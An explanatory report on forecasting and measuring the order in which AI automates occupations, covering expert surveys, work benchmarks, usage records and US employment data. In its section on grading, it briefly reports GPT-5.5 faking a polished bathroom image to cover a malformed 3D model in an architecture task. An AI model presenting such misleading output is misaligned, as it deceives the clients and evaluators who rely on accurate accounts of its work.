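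The forecasts were also too coarse to capture much of the order, because the median was exactly ten years for 15 of the 32 milestones. By 2023, AI had met six of those 15, such as writing Python code, but not the other nine, which included assembling LEGO sets and outrunning people in a 5-kilometer race.

### The 2022 panel did worse

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the writer Scott Alexander compared both panels' forecasts with the dates on which AI met each milestone. For the 2022 panel, he found a correlation of only about 0.1 to 0.2 between the predicted and actual order of the milestones, even though that panel had seen six more years of progress than the earlier one.

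Some of the 2022 forecasts gave future dates for things AI could already do. The panel expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, but an AI called Pluribus had already beaten one of the tournament's champions in 2019. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey ended and, according to the judges Alexander cites, met five more milestones that the experts had put four to ten years away.

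Alexander suggests that many respondents pick a number of years that sounds right for the difficulty of the problem, whatever the current year is. Between 2016 and 2022, the predicted date of the median milestone moved three years later, about half the six-year shift that would be expected if respondents had given the same number of years both times. If he is right, the 2016 panel's good timing was partly luck.

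The habit should distort the order less, since harder problems would still get larger numbers. But the 2016 panel's order wasn't much better than the 2022 panel's. Across all 32 milestones, the rank correlation between the 2016 medians and Alexander's dates is about 0.25, with the unmet milestones tied for last. A random order would do as well about one time in twelve.

### The same test in December 2026

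More milestones have become achievable since then. The table below shows the same test for twelve of them, chosen to cover games, robotics, speech, text, code and mathematics. Tied milestones are each given the average of their ranks.

| Milestone | Predicted years from 2016 | Predicted rank | When AI met it | Rank if math came 8th and 9th | Rank if math came last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3 | 1 | 2019 | 1 | 1 |
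| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 4 | 2 | Not by early 2023 | 11 | 9 |
| Group images of unfamiliar objects | 4.5 | 3 | 2021 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Answer simple factual questions | 5 | 4 | 2022 | 5 | 5 |
| Fold laundry | 5.5 | 5 | Not by early 2023 | 11 | 9 |
| Phone banking | 6 | 6 | Not by early 2023 | 11 | 9 |
| High school history essay | 7 | 7 | 2023 | 7 | 7 |
| Transcribe speech | 10 | 9 | 2022 | 5 | 5 |
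| Simple Python programs | 10 | 9 | 2021 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 10 | 9 | 2022 | 5 | 5 |
| Match the best in the Putnam math competition | 35 | 11 | By 2026 | 8 | 11 |
| Prove publishable theorems | 50 | 12 | 2026 | 9 | 12 |
| **Rank correlation with prediction** | | | | **0.16** | **0.47** |

The dates up to 2023 are Alexander's. The rest of the table depends on several judgement calls:

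- Levermore marked the essay as unmet in February 2023, while Alexander dates it to that year. It ranks seventh either way.
- Both scorers judged Angry Birds, laundry and phone banking unmet in early 2023, so these must rank below the first seven. Their later dates are left open, and the last two columns show how much that matters.
- The theorem milestone requires AI to work routinely and autonomously, and to come up with the theorems itself. AI settled several famous open problems in 2026, including the Riemann hypothesis, which is far harder than the milestone requires. But the problems already existed, and a mathematician guided part of that proof. The table counts the milestone as met, though a strict reader might not.
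- Putnam problems have known solutions, so the table assumes that AI able to settle famous open problems can also match the best contestants, and that it reached this level first.

The correlation is between 0.12 and 0.49 however the last five milestones are ordered, so the experts' order is not a good forecast in any of these cases. Even the top of that range is below 0.50, a score that a random ordering of twelve items exceeds about one time in twenty. The lower half of the range seems more likely, because robots still failed at most household tasks in 2025, which suggests that the laundry milestone was reached late, if it has been reached at all. If phone banking was reached before the mathematics, and laundry and Angry Birds have not yet been reached, the correlation is 0.22.

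The choice of milestones probably flatters the experts slightly. In early 2023, these twelve would have given 0.32, compared with 0.25 for all 32.

Nearly all of the agreement comes from mathematics. Without the two mathematical milestones, the correlation is at most 0.11, whatever order the other three came in. The experts were right that advanced mathematics would take longer than transcribing speech or writing a school essay, but they predicted about 2051 for the Putnam competition and 2066 for the theorems. A rank correlation doesn't measure how late those dates are. For someone relying on the forecast as a warning, predicting mathematical research decades too late is a much worse error than predicting Angry Birds too early.

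### The newest forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results for April and May 2026. The panel considered AI that could do at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, better than a 90th-percentile professional and at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

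The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such AI exists. Assuming this happens, the median forecast date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The middle 50% of the experts' dates ranged from 2039 to 2065.

This is a forecast of when AI will have finished automating desk work, and it doesn't give the order in which jobs will be automated. It is also a forecast of the panel's own future opinion, which could lag behind the technology. Questions of this kind are easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its first report on the panel after readers found an error involving one such question, according to an update on its *Introducing LEAP*.

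The panel's forecasts of time horizons are closer to what an early warning needs. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system completes with a given success rate. When the survey opened on April 20, the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours on software tasks, as measured by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so over 80% of the increase that the median expert expected by the end of the year had happened within three weeks.

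Mathematics surprised this panel as well. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts in August and September 2025, partly about the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open problems that includes the Riemann hypothesis. According to Bazir's summary, the experts gave AI a 20% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve one by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040. AI did so little more than a year after the survey. Events with a 20% chance do happen, so this alone doesn't show that the panel was badly calibrated, but the error is in the same direction as the 2016 panel's.

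The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The economists also ranked occupations by how they expected employment to change through 2030. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* reports that their answers were fairly consistent, though agreement is only weak evidence that the order is right.

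Metaculus, a website where people compete to make accurate forecasts, has published more detailed forecasts. According to *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, Metaculus forecasters expect employment to fall by 17.2% by 2035 in the occupations most exposed to AI and to grow by 4.6% in the least exposed. They expect the largest falls among software developers, financial specialists and people who sell services. In later forecasts on Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, total employment is 1% higher in 2027 but 4% lower in 2035. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, by contrast, projects growth of about 3% by 2035.

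Software developers are thus near the front of the Metaculus order, whereas AI researchers in 2023 most often named computer and mathematical jobs as the last that AI would be able to do. AI became much better at programming between the two forecasts, which probably explains part of the difference. The rest may come from differences between the questions, because employers could need far fewer programmers well before AI can do everything a programmer does. An early fall in programming jobs therefore wouldn't prove the researchers wrong.

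## Observing the order in tests of AI and in records of its use

An observer can test a predicted order only by comparing it with an actual one. Observers can see both the capability order and the use order before employment changes, but different jobs come first in each.

### Tests built from real work

To get a capability order, testers collect tasks from many occupations, have AI do them, and ask people who know the work to grade the results. The simplest order ranks occupations by AI's success rate. If testers repeat the test with each new model, they can also rank occupations by the date AI first passed some threshold, such as matching a human expert half the time. Dates are better for an early warning, because AI may score 90% in two occupations today but have passed the threshold in one a year before the other.

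The best-known test of this kind is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, OpenAI picked up to five occupations with the highest total pay among those in which at least 60% of the tasks are digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. OpenAI published 220 of these, five per occupation, and they take an expert an average of nearly seven hours each.

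Other professionals in the same occupation graded the published tasks by comparing AI's work with a human expert's, without labels showing which was which. Each model did each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt. A model's score for one occupation therefore comes from 45 comparisons on only five tasks.

The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index to test AI on work that freelancers had mostly already done for pay. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) describe the test in *Remote Labor Index*. They recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork and bought samples of their past projects, each with its brief, input files and finished product. They then added some work from elsewhere and discarded unsuitable projects, which left 240 in fields such as architecture, game development, product design and data analysis. The median project took a professional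 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three evaluators decide by majority vote whether the AI's version meets the brief as well as the professional's does, and whether a reasonable client would accept it.

### The latest scores

The two tests give very different results for the same model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that GPT-5.5 matched or beat the human expert on 84.9% of GDPval tasks. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the model succeeded in 6.3% of Remote Labor Index projects.

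Much of the gap probably comes from differences in the kind of work tested. Most GDPval tasks end in a document, spreadsheet or set of slides, while many Remote Labor Index projects require AI to operate professional software for 3D design, video or sound. Neither percentage is an estimate of how much of the economy's work AI can do.

Both scores have risen quickly. The best result on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8%, or about 38 of the 240 projects, for Claude Fable 5. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports the new record as 16.1%, set in July 2026. When GDPval launched, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert 47.6% of the time.

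OpenAI's launch table for GPT-5.5 gives only overall scores, but these still limit how many occupations could have scored low. Every occupation has the same number of tasks, so an average of 84.9% means that at most 13 of the 44 occupations were below 50%. In at least 31 occupations, AI matched the expert half the time or more. For an early warning, it would be useful to know which occupations these were and when each one reached 50%.

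More recent scores compare AI models with one another instead of with people. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), which announced the company's next model, reports results from an adaptation of GDPval by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. This version converts comparisons between models' outputs into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first at 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856. The margins of error are about 26 points, so the three models are tied.

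These ratings can also fall when a company releases a new model. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol, and noted that Astra took only 24 turns per task, compared with Sol's 45. Astra may have put less effort into each task, so its lower rating probably doesn't reflect a loss of ability.

### Which jobs lead and trail

GDPval's scores by occupation date from its launch in 2025. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says ChatGPT can already do some work tasks*, Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest for counter and rental clerks (81%) and for shipping, receiving and inventory clerks (76%). It scored 17% for industrial engineers and for film and video editors, and 2% for audio and video technicians. Software development ranked near the top. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that graders usually preferred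 the software development work of both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 to the human expert's.

The result for audio and video technicians is less informative than it looks, because the score partly measures whether the model could open the files and partly whether it could draw. In a later version of their paper, Patwardhan and colleagues list the types of file each model could handle, and Claude Opus 4.1 could not open sound or video files. Some of the occupation's tasks don't involve sound, such as drawing a one-page diagram of where a touring band's microphones and monitors go on stage.

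Audio tasks were among the first that AI completed successfully on the Remote Labor Index. Mazeika and colleagues found that the few successes in 2025 included separating vocals from accompaniment, making sound effects for a retro video game, and merging voice-overs with music. AI also did well at making logos and advertisements, writing reports and coding interactive charts. It often failed at architecture, game development and web development, where it had to look at or interact with its own work to find mistakes.

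An observer using GDPval would therefore put audio work last in the order, while one using the Remote Labor Index would put it near the front. GDPval scores a job title and the Remote Labor Index scores a type of project, which is another reason to define a marker by its tasks and not its job title.

The tests also give different results on whether longer work is harder for AI. Models did best on GDPval tasks that took under two hours, and their success declined steadily as tasks got longer. On the Remote Labor Index, the success rate is flat or rises slightly with the time a professional needed. The Center for AI Safety points out that AI can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but can't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. Ranking projects by length would not predict which ones AI does first.

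### How far the ranking depends on the grading

GDPval has only five tasks per occupation, so small differences between occupations mean little. If all 45 comparisons were independent, the standard error on the counter clerks' 81% would be about 6 percentage points. If the result depended entirely on which five tasks OpenAI included, it would be about 18 points. The counter clerks and shipping clerks are effectively tied. Both are probably ahead of the industrial engineers, since a gap of about 60 points is hard to explain by chance.

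Graders also disagree with one another. Two experts judging the same GDPval comparison agreed 71% of the time, and OpenAI's automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index agreed 94.4% of the time, but AI failed almost every project in 2025, and two evaluators who each passed a random 3% of projects would also agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI's work improves.

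The standard for a pass matters even more. Patwardhan and colleagues asked further experts to look again at the tasks GPT-5 had lost. They rated the work bad or catastrophic about 29% of the time. Mostly they rated it acceptable but worse than the human's, and some experts thought it was better. GPT-5 had matched or beaten the expert on about 39% of tasks, so counting all usable work as a pass would have raised its score to roughly 82%. The looser standard could also reorder occupations, because AI would gain more in jobs where most errors are harmless than in jobs where errors are dangerous.

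In other tests, the gaps between occupations look smaller or the ranking looks less stable. A study at MIT in which workers graded AI's output found success rates of about 50% to 69% across job families, a much narrower range than GDPval's 2% to 81%. In *JobBench*, which also scores models by occupation, an occupation's score can depend heavily on the model. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 have similar overall scores, from 36.7 to 38.9, but they score 19, 23 and 51 for bookkeeping and accounting clerks, so bookkeeping could rank early or late depending on which model the observer tested. Using the best score from any model in each occupation comes closer to measuring what AI can do, though it also favors lucky results.

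Replacing human graders with AI would make frequent testing affordable. The Center for AI Safety tried this with an automated judge tuned on older models. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as human graders did, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, of which human graders passed 8.3%. It still ranked the models almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

That result is about the order of models, and an order of occupations could be more fragile. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, while its 3D model was crude and malformed. Someone had to open the 3D file to see the problem. A judge that can't reliably open and inspect such files would overrate design work in particular, which would move it up the ranking of occupations.

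### From conversations to a use order

Companies that run AI models can see what people use them for. To order occupations by use, researchers use software to match each conversation to the closest task in O*NET, then count the conversations matched to each occupation's tasks. A request to fix an error in a program, for instance, adds to the count for programmers.

A plain total of AI use can mislead, because one popular task could put an occupation first even if people use AI for nothing else in that job. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, address this by estimating how much of each job people use AI for. Their measure, observed exposure, starts from tasks that are rated feasible in the Eloundou scores and that people use Claude for often enough at work. The usage data come from the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude.

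They then weight each task by how people use Claude for it. Fully automated use gets full weight, while use in which Claude assists a person gets half. Finally, they average the tasks according to how much working time each one takes. In simplified form:

observed exposure = Σ (task's share of working time × weight for how people use AI)

Here is how that would work for an insurance claims adjuster, with invented figures:

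| Task | Share of time | Use of Claude | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write decision letters | 20% | 60% automated, 40% assisted | 0.8 | 0.160 |
| Summarize statements | 15% | All assisted | 0.5 | 0.075 |
| Calculate payments | 10% | All automated | 1 | 0.100 |
| Look up coverage in company records | 20% | Too little to count | 0 | 0 |
| Inspect buildings and meet claimants | 35% | Not feasible | 0 | 0 |
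| **Observed exposure** | **100%** | | | **0.335** |

The half weight for assisted use is a judgement call, and it can change the order. Suppose people in a second job use Claude for 60% of their working time, but always as an assistant. That job scores 0.30, just below the adjuster. If assisted use counted fully, the second job would score 0.60 and the adjuster only 0.45. The second job overtakes the adjuster when the weight passes about 0.6.

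Giving more weight to automated use makes sense for a signal of what AI can do alone, because when an assistant drafts half a letter, the person still has to notice what is wrong with it. But automated use in Claude's records isn't quite automation in the economists' sense, since an employee may still check the output afterward.

Anthropic found that computer programmers had the highest observed exposure, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry keyers scored 67%. About 30% of workers are in occupations that scored zero, including cooks, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics.

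Even in the leading fields, AI use is far below what the Eloundou scores treat as feasible. For computer and mathematical jobs as a group, the feasible share is 94%, while observed exposure is 33%. Use could grow a great deal without any new AI ability, so a rise in observed exposure is weak evidence of an advance in AI unless a test also shows one.

### The Copilot applicability score

Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft built their measure from conversations with Bing Copilot, a chatbot attached to the company's search engine. They separate what the user was trying to do from what the AI did. If someone asks how to fix a printer, the user's goal is to repair equipment, but the AI's action is explaining. This distinction is useful for a warning signal because an AI's ability to explain repairs isn't evidence that it can do them.

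The researchers match both sides of each conversation to broad work activities in O*NET. They measure success by whether Copilot completed the task, what users thought of the answer, and how much of the activity Copilot could handle, which they call scope. For one ranking, they multiply the completion rate by the share of conversations in which Copilot showed at least moderate scope. If Copilot completed 80% of requests for an activity but showed at least moderate scope in half of the conversations, the activity would score 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

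The correction for scope matters because completing requests is only weakly correlated with handling much of an activity (0.22 for the AI's actions). For example, a chatbot can answer every small question an engineer asks and still be unable to do most of the engineering.

Copilot did best at communicating, explaining and writing, which were also largely what it did most often. Programming was the most common use in the Claude records. Both companies could be measuring their own users accurately, since people who want an explanation may go to a search chatbot and people who write software may go to Claude.

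### Where the two orders disagree

The following comparison uses GDPval's scores for Claude Opus 4.1 and Anthropic's observed exposure:

| Job | Capability order | Use order |
|---|---|---|
| Software developers and computer programmers | Near the front | First (programmers, 75%) |
| Counter and rental clerks | At the front (81%) | Not among the jobs Anthropic names as most exposed |
| Shipping, receiving and inventory clerks | Near the front (76%) | Not among the jobs Anthropic names as most exposed |
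| Data entry keyers | Not tested | Near the front (67%) |

Only software is clearly near the front of both orders. The clerks may rank higher in the capability order than in the use order because their employers have not adopted Claude, or because GDPval's five desk tasks are a poor sample of jobs done at a counter or in a warehouse. The first explanation would mean that AI has an ability the use order doesn't yet reflect, and the second that the capability order is wrong.

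Customer service representatives rank second in the use order, partly because companies increasingly build Claude into their own customer service software. GDPval includes the occupation but leaves out communication between people, which is most of the job, so it is a poor test of whether AI can replace these workers.

The gap between what AI can do and what people use it for can be clearer in single tasks than in whole jobs. According to the Eloundou scores, a language model could speed up the task of authorizing drug refills by itself. Anthropic thinks that rating is correct, but had not seen anyone use Claude for the task. An order based on records of use would not show this ability, although AI may well have had it for years.

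### Biases in both orders

An order of occupations based on one AI company's usage records depends on who its customers are. If Anthropic signed up many banks next year, financial analysts would rise in the order even if Claude had not improved at finance tasks. The records also show the task but not necessarily the worker's occupation, so a biologist who writes code with Claude can add to the programmers' score. Combining records from several companies would help with the first problem but not the second.

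Both orders leave out physical work. GDPval covers only occupations that are mostly digital, and the Remote Labor Index excludes projects that need physical labor. Conversations with a chatbot can show a mechanic asking for advice, but not a robot changing a tire. An observer would need separate tests of robots to find out where manual jobs belong in the order.

The choice of tasks also tends to favor AI. GDPval's published tasks cover only 208 of the 1,470 O*NET tasks in its occupations, and they come with clear instructions and all the files needed. When Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect AI to become more useful as it improves on such tests, but they argue that the tasks are too self-contained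 for a high score to mean that AI can do the whole job.

The Remote Labor Index leaves out work that involves dealing with clients or belonging to a team. That probably raises AI's scores, and it means that neither test measures whether AI can persuade a reluctant customer. Some of the index's other exclusions may lower AI's scores. Mazeika and colleagues left out back-end software development, though AI is good at coding, because evaluators couldn't easily judge it on their platform.

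If AI learned to do a task that the Eloundou raters had ruled out in 2023, the task would add nothing to observed exposure, even if people used Claude for it every day. Such tasks account for only 3% of Claude's use so far, but a surprising new ability would appear among them, so anyone using these records as a warning should look at them separately.

Tests of AI are slowly covering more occupations. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) introduces 83 tasks from 36 occupations that GDPval lacks, including bioinformatics scientists and purchasing managers. Together the two sets cover 80 occupations, still a small part of the roughly one thousand that O*NET lists.

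The companies that sell AI also produced much of this evidence. OpenAI created GDPval, and Anthropic and Microsoft analyzed conversations with their own products. There is no sign that OpenAI rigged its test, since a competitor's model came first at launch. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, which lets others rerun them but also lets developers train their models on similar work. Such training could raise scores in the tested occupations ahead of the rest. The Remote Labor Index is better protected against this because 230 of its 240 projects are private.

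Usage records are harder to check because outsiders can't read the conversations behind them, and have to trust the company's decisions about which conversations were for work and which uses were automated. An observer can at least compare the order across companies and give more weight to a job that moves up the order at every company, especially if AI's test scores for the same tasks rise too.

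## Observing the order in employment and comparing it with the predictions

In US data, customer service and other clerical jobs have shrunk first, while most of the professions that rank high on exposure scores are still growing. Exposure scores do better at predicting which jobs are losing young workers. Researchers disagree about how much of either pattern AI has caused.

### Where the employment figures come from

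The most detailed US source is the Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of employers, which covers about 1.1 million workplaces. It records how many people work in each occupation in each industry, such as the number of bookkeepers in construction. The economist Gad Levanon used it in 2026 to test two exposure scores and described its faults. The industry figures pool three years of responses, so those for 2025, published in May 2026, contain little information about 2025. The government also split and renumbered many computing occupations in 2018, and part of the fall in the number of "programmers" comes from employers calling them "developers" instead.

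The survey also leaves out freelancers, so its figures can overstate or understate job losses in translation and graphic design. A translator's move from a company to freelance work looks like a lost job, and the figures miss freelancers who run out of work.

The Current Population Survey interviews about 60,000 households a month and includes freelancers. Researchers get the data within weeks. Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, used it to follow employment up to June 2026. But the survey reaches few people in any one occupation, and it has no data for October 2025 because of a government shutdown. It also assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job. Someone who has never worked as a programmer therefore doesn't count as an unemployed programmer, so employers can stop hiring beginners without raising the occupation's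 unemployment rate.

Payroll records cover many workers and are available quickly. The payroll company ADP serves about one in six American workers, according to Fortune (2026), and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* (2026) publishes monthly figures from ADP's records. The dashboard follows the same firms for five years, so changes in ADP's customer list do not look like changes in employment. But this leaves out new firms, which may organize their work around AI from the start.

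### Separating an occupation from its industries

An occupation can shrink because its industries are shrinking, even if nothing has changed about the job itself. To remove this effect, a researcher can calculate how fast the occupation would have grown if it had simply kept pace with its industries:

expected growth = Σ (share of the occupation's jobs in an industry × that industry's growth)

Suppose half of all bookkeepers work in an industry that shrinks by 4% a year, 30% in one that stays the same size, and 20% in one that grows by 5%. The expected growth in their number is −2% + 0% + 1% = −1%. If the number of bookkeepers actually falls by 5% a year, about 4 percentage points of the fall are specific to bookkeeping.

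Levanon separates the effects of occupation and industry on job growth with a regression that estimates both together, then expresses each result relative to the average job. The method fails for an occupation that exists in only one industry, because its growth can't be told apart from the industry's. Levanon therefore leaves out occupations that aren't spread widely enough across industries, including most of those in health care and education. The remaining occupations cover about 46% of employment.

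The adjustment can also hide an effect of AI. If AI reduced employment in every occupation in an industry by the same proportion, the method would attribute the whole loss to the industry. Comparing industries would reveal such a loss. Goldman Sachs made this comparison in August 2026 and, according to the Korean news site Newsway, found slower job growth since late 2022 in industries more exposed to AI automation, most clearly in Germany, Australia and the United States.

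### Levanon's comparison with exposure scores

Levanon compared 2015–19 with 2023–25, leaving out the pandemic years. These are some of the results, as growth per year relative to the average job after the industry adjustment:

| Occupation or group | 2015–19 | 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | +3.2% | −4.2% |
| Information and record clerks | +0.8% | −4.4% |
| Art and design workers | +2.8% | −2.7% |
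| Human resources specialists | +6.6% | +1.6% |
| Secretaries | −2.5% | +0.9% |
| Lawyers | +1.8% | +2.5% |
| Engineers | +1.6% | +2.9% |
| Life scientists | +2.0% | +4.1% |
| Operations managers | +4.7% | +5.5% |

Customer service is the most important row because it employs 2.9 million people and was growing until recently. Changes in industry explain little of the clerical decline, since adjusting for them only reduces it from 5.0% to 4.8% a year.

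Levanon then checked whether exposure scores had predicted the pattern across 29 groups of white-collar occupations. If the most exposed groups were losing jobs first, the correlation between exposure and job growth would be clearly negative. It was +0.28 for the Felten score and +0.05 for the Eloundou score. Weighting the groups by employment made the Felten correlation more positive and left the Eloundou correlation near zero.

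This is a hard test, since a score gets no credit for ranking accountants ahead of roofers.

Levanon overstates the result by describing the actual order as close to the reverse of the predicted one. With 29 groups, chance produces a correlation beyond ±0.37 about one time in twenty, so neither score's correlation is clearly different from zero. The Eloundou score could have a modest negative relationship with growth that this test was too small to detect. Still, neither score was a good guide to which white-collar groups would shrink by 2025.

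Data on occupational groups also miss some of the order, because employment can rise in one occupation and fall in another within the same group. In computing, the number of programmers, web developers and software testers fell in 2023–25, while the number of software developers grew by about 2% a year and the number of data scientists by about 17%. Levanon attributes such differences to codifiability, or how completely a job can be reduced to a process that can be specified and checked.

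### Whether clerical jobs are falling because of AI

A reader commenting on Levanon's post argues instead that companies hired too many customer service and administrative staff from 2020 to 2022 and would have cut them even without AI. In this reader's view, executives could then publicly blame AI rather than admit their mistake. The industry adjustment can't rule this out, because companies in every industry could have overhired the same kinds of workers.

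Levanon agrees that the data can't establish that the decline began with the arrival of generative AI, and that offshoring or cheaper labor could also have caused it. But Levanon argues that a general hiring slowdown wouldn't affect programmers but not software developers. That is a reasonable reply to a theory about hiring in general, though it is less convincing against the reader's version, in which companies overhired for particular jobs.

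Later data should help separate the two explanations. A correction for overhiring should end once companies have cut the extra staff, whereas losses from automation should continue and spread. Levanon expects three occupations that were still growing or roughly flat to start declining within two to three years: claims adjusters, compensation and benefits specialists, and cost estimators. Overhiring in customer service would not explain those declines.

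### How Frey and Osborne's order has fared

Frey and Osborne's 2013 probabilities of automation are old enough to compare with a longer period. Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, did this for 70 occupations between 2019 and 2024. The medians here are calculated from the paper's lists:

| Frey and Osborne's risk | Occupations | Number that shrank | Average change in employment | Median change |
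|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (70% or more) | 36 | 21 | −3% | −3.5% |
| Moderate (30% to 70%) | 18 | 11 | −6% | −7.5% |
| Low (under 30%) | 16 | 8 | +8% | +0.5% |

Low-risk occupations did best on average, as predicted, but half of them still shrank. The averages give every occupation the same weight, however few people it employs, so unusual cases have a large effect. Employment of people who work as models rose by 131%. Without them, the high-risk average would be about −6%, the same as the moderate-risk average. Much of the 8% average rise in low-risk occupations also comes from prosthodontists, specialist dentists whose employment grew by 55%.

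The predicted order was partly right at its extremes. Employment fell by 51% among telemarketers, who had a 99% probability of automation, and by 47% among switchboard operators. But it rose by 28% among industrial truck operators, who had a 93% probability. Customer service representatives had a probability of only 55%, and their employment fell by 7%.

Broady and colleagues selected occupations that scored very high or very low on how well Microsoft's Copilot can help with the work, so the 70 aren't a cross-section of the economy. The 36 with high Copilot scores are mostly desk jobs or jobs dealing with customers. Among these, the rank correlation between Frey and Osborne's order and the order of job losses is about 0.21. A random order would produce a correlation at least that high about one time in nine.

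The Copilot scores predicted employment less well. Total employment rose by 4% in the high-scoring occupations and fell by about 1% in the low-scoring ones. Most of that gap dates from the pandemic and the recovery, before many people used AI at work. In 2024, the high-scoring occupations shrank slightly, while the low-scoring ones grew by 2.4%. One year is too short to establish a trend, but a comparison that starts in 2019 can easily hide a recent change.

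### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence that exposure predicts employment losses is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which used ADP payroll records on millions of workers to compare more and less exposed occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 16% relative to the least exposed, after controlling for changes at each firm. There was no such fall among more experienced workers in the same occupations.

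Only part of the 16% relative decline comes from a fall in employment. The number of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell by 6% between late 2022 and September 2025, while the number of older workers in them rose by 6% to 9%. The rest of the relative decline comes from growth in the less exposed jobs.

The controls account for some other explanations. Comparing workers within the same firm, for example, would remove the effect of high interest rates if they led a company to cut jobs equally across occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that entry-level employment fell in occupations where people mostly use Claude to automate tasks and grew in those where people mostly use it as an assistant. Displacement by AI would produce this pattern, though the researchers caution that other factors may contribute.

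The gap has since widened. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) put it at 19% in their August 2026 revision, which uses data through June, but still found no widespread job displacement across the economy. Richardson reports in *Canaries Dashboard* that July employment was 0.1% higher than a year earlier in highly exposed occupations and 1.1% higher in the least exposed.

Dominski and colleagues found a similar pattern in the household survey, using a different score. They had three AI models rate what AI could do in each occupation at four stages, from before chatbots to today's agents, and measured how much each occupation's exposure had risen. They then compared employment in the first half of 2023 with the first half of 2026. The number of workers under 30 fell by about 8% for each standard deviation of extra exposure, which is roughly the gap between an average office job and an average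 computer job. A comparison of the years before ChatGPT showed no such pattern.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The three-year comparison ending in late 2025 gives a fall of about 3%, and the one ending a quarter later gives 8%. A change that large in three months is probably partly noise.

The study is more informative about which occupations lost young workers. Office and administrative jobs account for 42% of the estimate, and customer service representatives alone make up about a quarter of it. Computer and mathematical jobs, where exposure rose most, account for only 2%. About two fifths of the estimate comes from jobs with small increases in exposure, such as nursing, where the number of young workers held steady or grew. Growth in nursing can make customer service look worse by comparison, regardless of AI's effects.

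These jobs seem to be losing young workers mainly because employers hire fewer of them. Unemployment among young people who had worked in exposed occupations did not rise. The losses were concentrated among those without a college degree. This helps explain why *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no jump in graduate unemployment in summer 2026. Graduates had smaller losses, and unemployment figures can miss people who were never hired.

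### Exposed jobs weakened before ChatGPT

If AI caused these losses, they should have begun after AI came into wide use. But *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) found in US unemployment insurance records that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations started to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's launch that November. The risk leveled off after the launch.

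The rise followed interest rates closely. For example, workers in exposed jobs normally claim unemployment benefits less often than construction workers, but the difference shrank as the Federal Reserve raised rates. Once Frank and colleagues accounted for interest rates, exposure after ChatGPT's launch explained almost nothing more.

People looking for a first job usually can't claim unemployment insurance, so data on claims mostly miss them. Frank and colleagues therefore examined more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles as well. Graduates from 2021 onward entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes had, and again the gap opened before ChatGPT was released.

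This is strong evidence against treating November 2022 as the start of AI's effect. Anyone who compares employment just before and after that date is likely to attribute some of the effect of interest rates to AI. This evidence is weaker for 2026, because the insurance records end in October 2025 and the LinkedIn job start dates end in December 2024. The Federal Reserve began cutting rates in September 2024, yet the payroll gap for young workers has widened since. Interest rates may have started the decline, and AI may have prolonged it.

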